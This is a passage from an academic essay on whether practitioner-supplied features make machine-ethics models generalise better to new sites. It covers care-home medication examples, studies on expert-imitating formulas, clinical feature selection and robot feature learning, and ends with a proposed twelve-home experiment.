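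The test can also show that a model gives weight to irrelevant features. Zhu and Lazar cite research by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. A model affected in this way could still write an excellent rubric, because the rubric would not show what had changed the model's verdict.

Such an experiment measures how much a feature counts for the model, but someone still has to say how much it should count. In the climbing case, that depends partly on medicine. Confusion at high altitude can be a sign of swelling in the brain, which can kill within a day and calls for immediate descent. A mountain doctor might therefore consider the dilemma nearly settled, but under the rubric an answer loses three points if it calls turning back universally correct.

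## Do practitioner-derived features generalise better?

A mountain doctor could add a fact to the climbing dilemma that the philosophers' marking scheme left out. Examples like this do not by themselves show that practitioners' features are better in general, or that a machine using them would perform better in unfamiliar settings.

### The claim and a direct test

Imagine two machines that learn from the same cases, with the same verdicts and the same learning method. Practitioners supplied the features for one machine. The system's authors chose an equally long list for the other. The claim is that the first machine will be right more often at sites where neither was trained. Write φ*ₚ* and φ*ₐ* for the practitioners' and authors' feature scores, and *fₚ* and *fₐ* for the rules learned from them. Then

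P(*fₚ*(φ*ₚ*(*x*)) = *v*) > P(*fₐ*(φ*ₐ*(*x*)) = *v*),

where *x* is a case from a new site and *v* is the right verdict.

The claim is about accuracy at the new site, not how much accuracy drops when the machine moves there. A machine that decides by flipping a coin is right half the time at every site, so its accuracy never drops, but it is too inaccurate to be useful.

None of the projects from GenEth to MoReBench ran such a test. The Ethical Turing Test had only one list of features, the medication robot took verdicts but not features from a carer, and the neonatal nurse study found new cues but did not train a machine on them. We therefore rely on indirect evidence from three areas of research.

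| Evidence | Did the source of the features change? | New sites? | Ethical verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas that imitate experts | Rarely, since experts and formulas normally share the same cues | Rarely | No |
| Clinical prediction models | Sometimes | Not in the closest comparison | No |
| Robots that people teach new features | Yes, but not from authors to practitioners | New arrangements of objects, not new workplaces | No |

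The clinical studies are the most relevant of the three, though even they are fairly weak evidence for a claim about ethics.

### Two care homes

An invented example shows how the claim could be true. Suppose a robot should alert a carer if a resident who refuses a tablet is confused, and otherwise leave her alone. The robot's designers did not think of confusion. They describe each refusal by the medicine's impact, which Ramanayake and Nallur score from 1 to 3 but which is either high or low here. An experienced carer suggests recording whether the resident seems confused.

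In home A, most residents on high-impact medicines live on the dementia floor, so impact matches confusion in 90 per cent of cases. Home B has no dementia floor, and impact matches confusion in only 50 per cent of cases. Staff in both homes score observed confusion correctly 80 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Right in home A | Right in home B |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if the medicine has a high impact | 90% | 50% |
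| Alert if the resident seems confused | 80% | 80% |

A developer with data only from home A would pick the authors' feature, which would work well there, and the mistake would show up only in home B.

Giving the machine both features does not solve the problem. Suppose that half of the refusals come from confusion and that errors in the two features are independent. If the medicine has a high impact but the resident seems lucid, the high impact multiplies the odds of confusion by 9 and the apparent lucidity divides them by 4. That leaves odds of 2.25 to 1, so the machine sends an alert. By the same arithmetic, it does nothing when the impact is low and the resident seems confused. The machine always follows the medicine's impact, so the carer's suggestion never changes what it does.

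Training on equal numbers of cases from both homes helps. Impact then matches confusion in only 70 per cent of cases, so the machine follows the carer's feature whenever the two disagree and is right 80 per cent of the time in each home.

Which rule is better for a wider launch depends on the other homes. If a share *q* of them resemble home B and the rest resemble home A, the authors' rule is right in 90 − 40*q* per cent of cases on average. It is less accurate than the carer's rule once more than a quarter of the homes resemble home B.

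The carer's feature works well in both homes because it records, if imperfectly, what the right verdict depends on. It doesn't matter who suggested it. An ethicist could have proposed "capacity to decide", which would have worked just as well, and a carer in home A could have said "keep an eye on the second floor", which would have produced another feature that fails in home B.

### Why practitioners might notice what lasts

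The claim would hold in general only if practitioners were better than authors at telling causes from things that merely accompany them. They have some advantages. A carer may see a resident's infection clear up and her refusals stop, while a designer with a table of missed doses sees only that the refusals stopped. A carer who has worked in several homes also knows which signs change from one to the next. Many of the neonatal nurses' cues were effects of infection on a baby's body, and those effects should be much the same in any hospital.

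*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) sorts methods for making clinical prediction models work in new places into two groups. Data-driven methods try to make a model robust using data alone, for example by developing it on more varied patients. Knowledge-driven methods start from known causal relationships and then train the model. A carer's account of why residents refuse tablets is an informal version of this causal knowledge, although carers can be wrong about causes.

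### Local habits, costly scores and long lists

Practitioners' decisions also reflect how their workplace does things. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data generated by clinicians' actions, including charges from the first day. The models predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full medical record. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

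A doctor's decision to order a test is a very informative feature that comes directly from a practitioner, but it is informative because doctors order the test when they are worried. In a hospital that gives everyone the test, it would provide no information. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* recommends training on local data for the most accurate predictions, because practice patterns differ, and does not establish how a model from one hospital would perform at another.

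Care homes have such habits too. Suppose that staff at one home call the doctor after every second refusal because an inspector once criticised them for waiting. "Second refusal" would then predict their verdicts very well, and a carer might sincerely name it as a reason. If most homes had the same inspector, the feature would even generalise, in that it would predict carers' verdicts elsewhere, but that would not make it a good reason to call the doctor.

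Practitioners' features can be laborious to score. A medicine's impact can come from a database, but somebody has to look at the resident to judge whether she is confused. If home B relied on agency staff who did not know the residents and scored confusion correctly only 55 per cent of the time, the carer's feature would perform barely better than the authors' feature. Shorter lists of features make good scoring more likely. *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024) describes another team that built a model with 89 features but deployed one with 19, which performed comparably.

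A long list of features also requires many cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a standard statistical model needs 15 to 20 cases for each feature before its weights do better on new cases than counting every feature equally. For the 70 cues the neonatal nurses described, that means 1,050 to 1,400 cases. With fewer, the machine may learn coincidences from its training site.

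This last objection partly supports consulting practitioners, since somebody has to shorten the list. *Exploring prognostic factors on vascular outcomes among maintenance dialysis patients*, a single-centre study with few events per variable, recommends choosing variables in advance and favouring a short, clinically plausible set.

### Formulas that beat the experts they imitate

Psychologists have long studied what happens when a simple formula replaces the expert it was copied from. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used 11 personality questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists judged from these scores alone whether each patient was more likely to be psychotic or neurotic.

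Goldberg built a formula for each psychologist by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's judgements, without using the real diagnoses. 86 per cent of the formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the corresponding psychologist did, and the average correlation was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When he built the formulas on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

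An equation shows where the difference comes from. The correlation between a judge's answers and the truth is

*r* = *G R*ₑ*R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

Here *R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues fits the truth, and *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum fits the judge's answers. *G* is the correlation between those two sums, and *C* measures any valid insight the judge has beyond a weighted sum. The imitating formula's correlation with the truth is *G R*ₑ.

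On average, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The formula's correlation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus about 0.05 for subtle judgement. Inconsistency lowered the psychologists' correlation by about 0.07, which is more than subtle judgement added.

The term *R*ₑ matters most for the choice of features because it limits how well any weighted sum of the 11 scores could have correlated with the diagnoses, in this case to 0.46. Raising that limit would have required a better cue, which neither the psychologists nor the formulas could add. The study is therefore good evidence about how to combine features, but it provides almost no evidence about who should specify them.

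Goldberg took the training and test cases from the same pool, so this isn't a test of new sites either. When he analysed the seven sites separately, the average formula's correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.48, even though the cues were the same at every site. At the site with the lowest correlation, the psychologists did better than their formulas.

Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, and a formula that imitated that average did no better. Asking more carers would likewise remove much of the noise in the medication robot's stored verdicts.

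### Choosing what to look at

Dawes compared five studies, including Goldberg's, and added formulas with weights of random size. He decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against the outcome. The table shows the average correlations with the truth.

| What people predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
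| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models built to imitate them in every study. Dawes concludes that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. If he is right, a designer should ask practitioners what to look for and use a formula to combine the features, which is nearly the opposite of how the medication robot was designed.

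There is less evidence that experts choose features well than that they combine them badly. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the coded features did. This shows that experts can score features well even when their overall ratings are poor, though scoring features is a different task from choosing them.

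In a study by Robert Libby, bank loan officers chose their own features, five financial ratios, and used them to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, they judged 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have been correct for about 80 per cent, so these experienced officers had asked for more information than they could use well.

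One of his examples is much closer to ethics. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents said it would cause terrible injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve, which produced three features: the chance of stopping someone from shooting back, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the available bullets. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers counted all three equally.

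The city council accepted a new bullet that stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to injure them. The experts' scores had shown that stopping power and injury depend on different properties of a bullet, so the two sides had less reason to disagree than they thought. Practitioners supplied the scores, while the people responsible for policy named the features. That division of work would suit a care home too, with residents and families helping to decide what matters and carers judging how far it is present.

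### How far the formulas' success carries over

Later research has made the advantage of formulas look smaller, at least against experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks. Formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated in 42 of the tasks and raised the correlation with the truth by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, although there was no clear evidence that expertise made a difference.

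Most of these tasks had an answer that someone could look up later, such as a stock price or a test score, but nobody can look up whether a carer was right to accept a refusal. The four tasks closest to the carer's case used somebody's judgement as the "right" answer, such as a physician's opinion of how severe a case was. The average gain in those four was 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so the formulas might have helped or done harm.

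A formula also repeats any mistake its judges share, such as underestimating pain in residents who cannot speak. Dawes's formulas work best when each feature counts in the same direction whatever the other features are. A daughter's presence may reassure one resident and put pressure on another, so no single weight for "family present" would suit both.

The safest result to carry over seems to be that elaborate weights add little once the features are good. This makes the choice of features more important, but it does not settle who should choose them.

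### Clinicians' lists against the computer's

Medical researchers have compared lists of features more directly. Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020), in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, trained models to predict which of 7,777 intensive care patients with asthma would die in hospital. A computer scored laboratory tests by how strongly changes in their results from before to after a treatment were associated with death. Three of the co-authors then reviewed 753 of these associations and kept the 82 that made clinical sense for asthma. These 82 involved 11 laboratory tests.

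The table gives the AUC for three common learning methods.

| Laboratory tests used | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's top 8 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Reviewers' 11 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Computer's top 16 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Computer's top 42 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Roe and colleagues emphasise that the reviewers' 11 tests did almost as well as the computer's 42. The comparison with the computer's top 16 may be more informative, because the lists are closer in length, and the reviewers' shorter list did slightly better with all three learning methods. However, a better automatic method might have closed the gap. For logistic regression, the computer added up separate scores for each pattern, so its top 16 may have included tests that largely repeated each other. For the other two methods, it ranked the tests by their weights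 in the model.

With logistic regression, adding patients' age group, sex and ethnicity to the 42 laboratory tests also raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73, a slightly bigger gain than going from 8 tests to 42.

All of the patients came from one Boston hospital, so the study cannot show whether the reviewers' list would have generalised better. The reviewers were also members of the research team, so practitioners and authors were not separate groups. They could only remove items from a list, so a nurse who thought fear in a patient's face was an important sign could not have added it.

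Other studies have similar gaps. *Evaluation of the impact of expert knowledge* (2025) examines how expert knowledge affects automatic feature engineering for health records, but ran all of its experiments on a single project. *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026), however, used a separate group of patients. In that group, a model with only clinical variables scored 0.668 on the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC. Adding algorithm-selected genes raised the score to 0.672 at best, but increased the overall prediction error. Models that used only genes did worse, and one was no better than chance.

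The ranking of the methods also changed between the original patients and the new ones, as it does for the two rules in homes A and B. This is a reason not to trust features just because they fit the original patients best. It is only weak evidence that clinicians pick better features, because clinical variables differ from gene measurements in what they measure as well as in how researchers select them.

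The clinical studies apply best to features with a medical component, such as confusion or pain, because the scores can be checked against a later examination. They help much less in deciding whether embarrassment in front of one's family should count against sending an alert.

### Robots that people teach new features

The carer and most of the other teachers described earlier could use only the features their robot's designers had given it. In 2021, Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed a way to overcome this limit, which they called feature expansive reward learning. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee across a desk, and a person pushes it away from a laptop. If the robot has no feature for closeness to the laptop, it may wrongly infer that the person wants it to stay nearer the table or move more slowly.

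In the new method, the person teaches the missing feature directly. They guide the arm from a position where the feature is strongly present, such as right above the laptop, to one where it is absent. The robot then trains a small neural network ψ to give earlier positions in this movement higher scores than later ones. For an earlier position *s* and a later one *s*′, the network learns from

P(*s* scores higher than *s*′) = *e*^ψ(*s*) / (*e*^ψ(*s*) + *e*^ψ(*s*′)),

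which is the kidney researchers' Bradley-Terry model in another form. The robot adds the new feature to its list and works out how much weight to give it.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with a method that learns everything from demonstrations of the whole task. Their robot needed less data and generalised better. They tested it on a real arm with seven joints and ran a user study in a simulator.

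These experiments support asking people for features as well as verdicts, but they do not show that practitioners are the right people to ask, because they did not compare practitioners with anyone else. They also tested generalisation only to new positions of the arm and the objects, not to new workplaces or cultures. Almost everyone can see how close a cup is to a laptop, but two carers may disagree about how confused a resident is.

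A care robot would have to be taught differently, since nobody can steer a resident from confused to lucid. A carer could instead rank recordings of past refusals from the most confused resident to the least. The robot could learn from that ranking only if the recordings captured the signs the carer used. If she relied on knowing that a resident always complains about the taste, a single recording would not contain that information.

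In 2025, Alexandra Forsey-Smerek, Julie Shah and Bobu worked on features whose importance depends on the context. For example, a robot should keep away from a hot stove but need not avoid a cold one. In a study with 12 people, participants taught a robot their own preferences of this kind. A care robot needs similar features, because a patient's refusal of medicine may matter more when the medicine is insulin.

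In the other project, Minyoung Hwang, Bobu and colleagues combined demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. A language model uses the instruction to identify which parts of the situation are relevant, and training then discourages the robot from responding to the rest. The team reported results up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

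Telling a machine what to ignore would solve the problem in the two-homes example. When the machine had both features and data only from home A, it relied on the medicine's impact. If a carer could say "it's whether she's confused that matters, whichever tablet it is", the machine would have to ignore the impact. Its accuracy would fall from 90 to 80 per cent in home A and rise from 50 to 80 per cent in home B. But the developer would have to trust the carer over the data from home A, and a carer who was wrong about the cause would do harm by making the machine ignore the wrong feature.

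### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the source of the features. Medicine refusals in care homes would suit it, because they are common and the choices are limited. Twelve homes providing 40 refusals each would give 480 cases.

Four groups would write the lists: ethicists, practitioners, members of the public (including residents and relatives) and system designers, who would stand in for the authors. All participants should come from outside the 12 homes. Every group would discuss the same sample incidents for the same length of time, with interviewers using the same methods. Otherwise one group's list might be better only because its interview was better. Each group would then rank its own suggestions and keep the top eight, so that the researchers would not choose among them as they did in the kidney allocation study.

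Trained observers would score every feature in every case without knowing which group had suggested it. Ordinary staff would score some of the cases during a normal shift. If the observers can recognise "seems unlike herself today" but a tired carer cannot, the feature will work in the study but not in practice.

Judges from all four groups, none of whom had helped to write a list, would give the verdicts. They would read a full account of each refusal instead of the feature scores, and they could ask the observer questions. They could also choose "ask her why" or "I can't tell", so nobody would have to pick the least bad option.

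The same learning method would then train a machine for each list on verdicts from eight homes and test it on the other four. Rotating the homes would let each serve as a new site once. With 320 training cases and eight features, there would be 40 cases per feature, twice the upper figure Dawes gives. The homes should differ in owners, staffing and routines. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) explains that testing a model on new patients from the same centre cannot reveal its dependence on that centre's habits.

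The number of homes matters more than the number of cases, because the claim is about new sites. If the practitioners' and authors' lists were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning at any one home. The practitioners' list would then win at ten or more of the 12 homes only 1.9 per cent of the time, but at nine or more 7.3 per cent of the time. The researchers could therefore require it to win at ten or more. The true chances would be slightly higher than these figures, because the machines would share some of their training data.

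Repeating the training and testing with each group's verdicts would show whose judgements the features fit. If the practitioners' list performs best at new homes whichever group is judging, that would be strong support for the claim, at least for refused medicines. If each list performs best only when its own group is judging, the features mostly carry that group's point of view to new homes, and someone would still have to decide whose verdicts should count.

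Two comparisons would be easy to add. One is a list of eight features drawn at random from everybody's suggestions. If it did as well as the practitioners' list, the source of a feature would matter less than having a large pool of suggestions. The other is a current language model given the full account of each refusal and no list. If it were more accurate than every list at the new homes, designers would have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth losing a set of features that a carer can read and correct.
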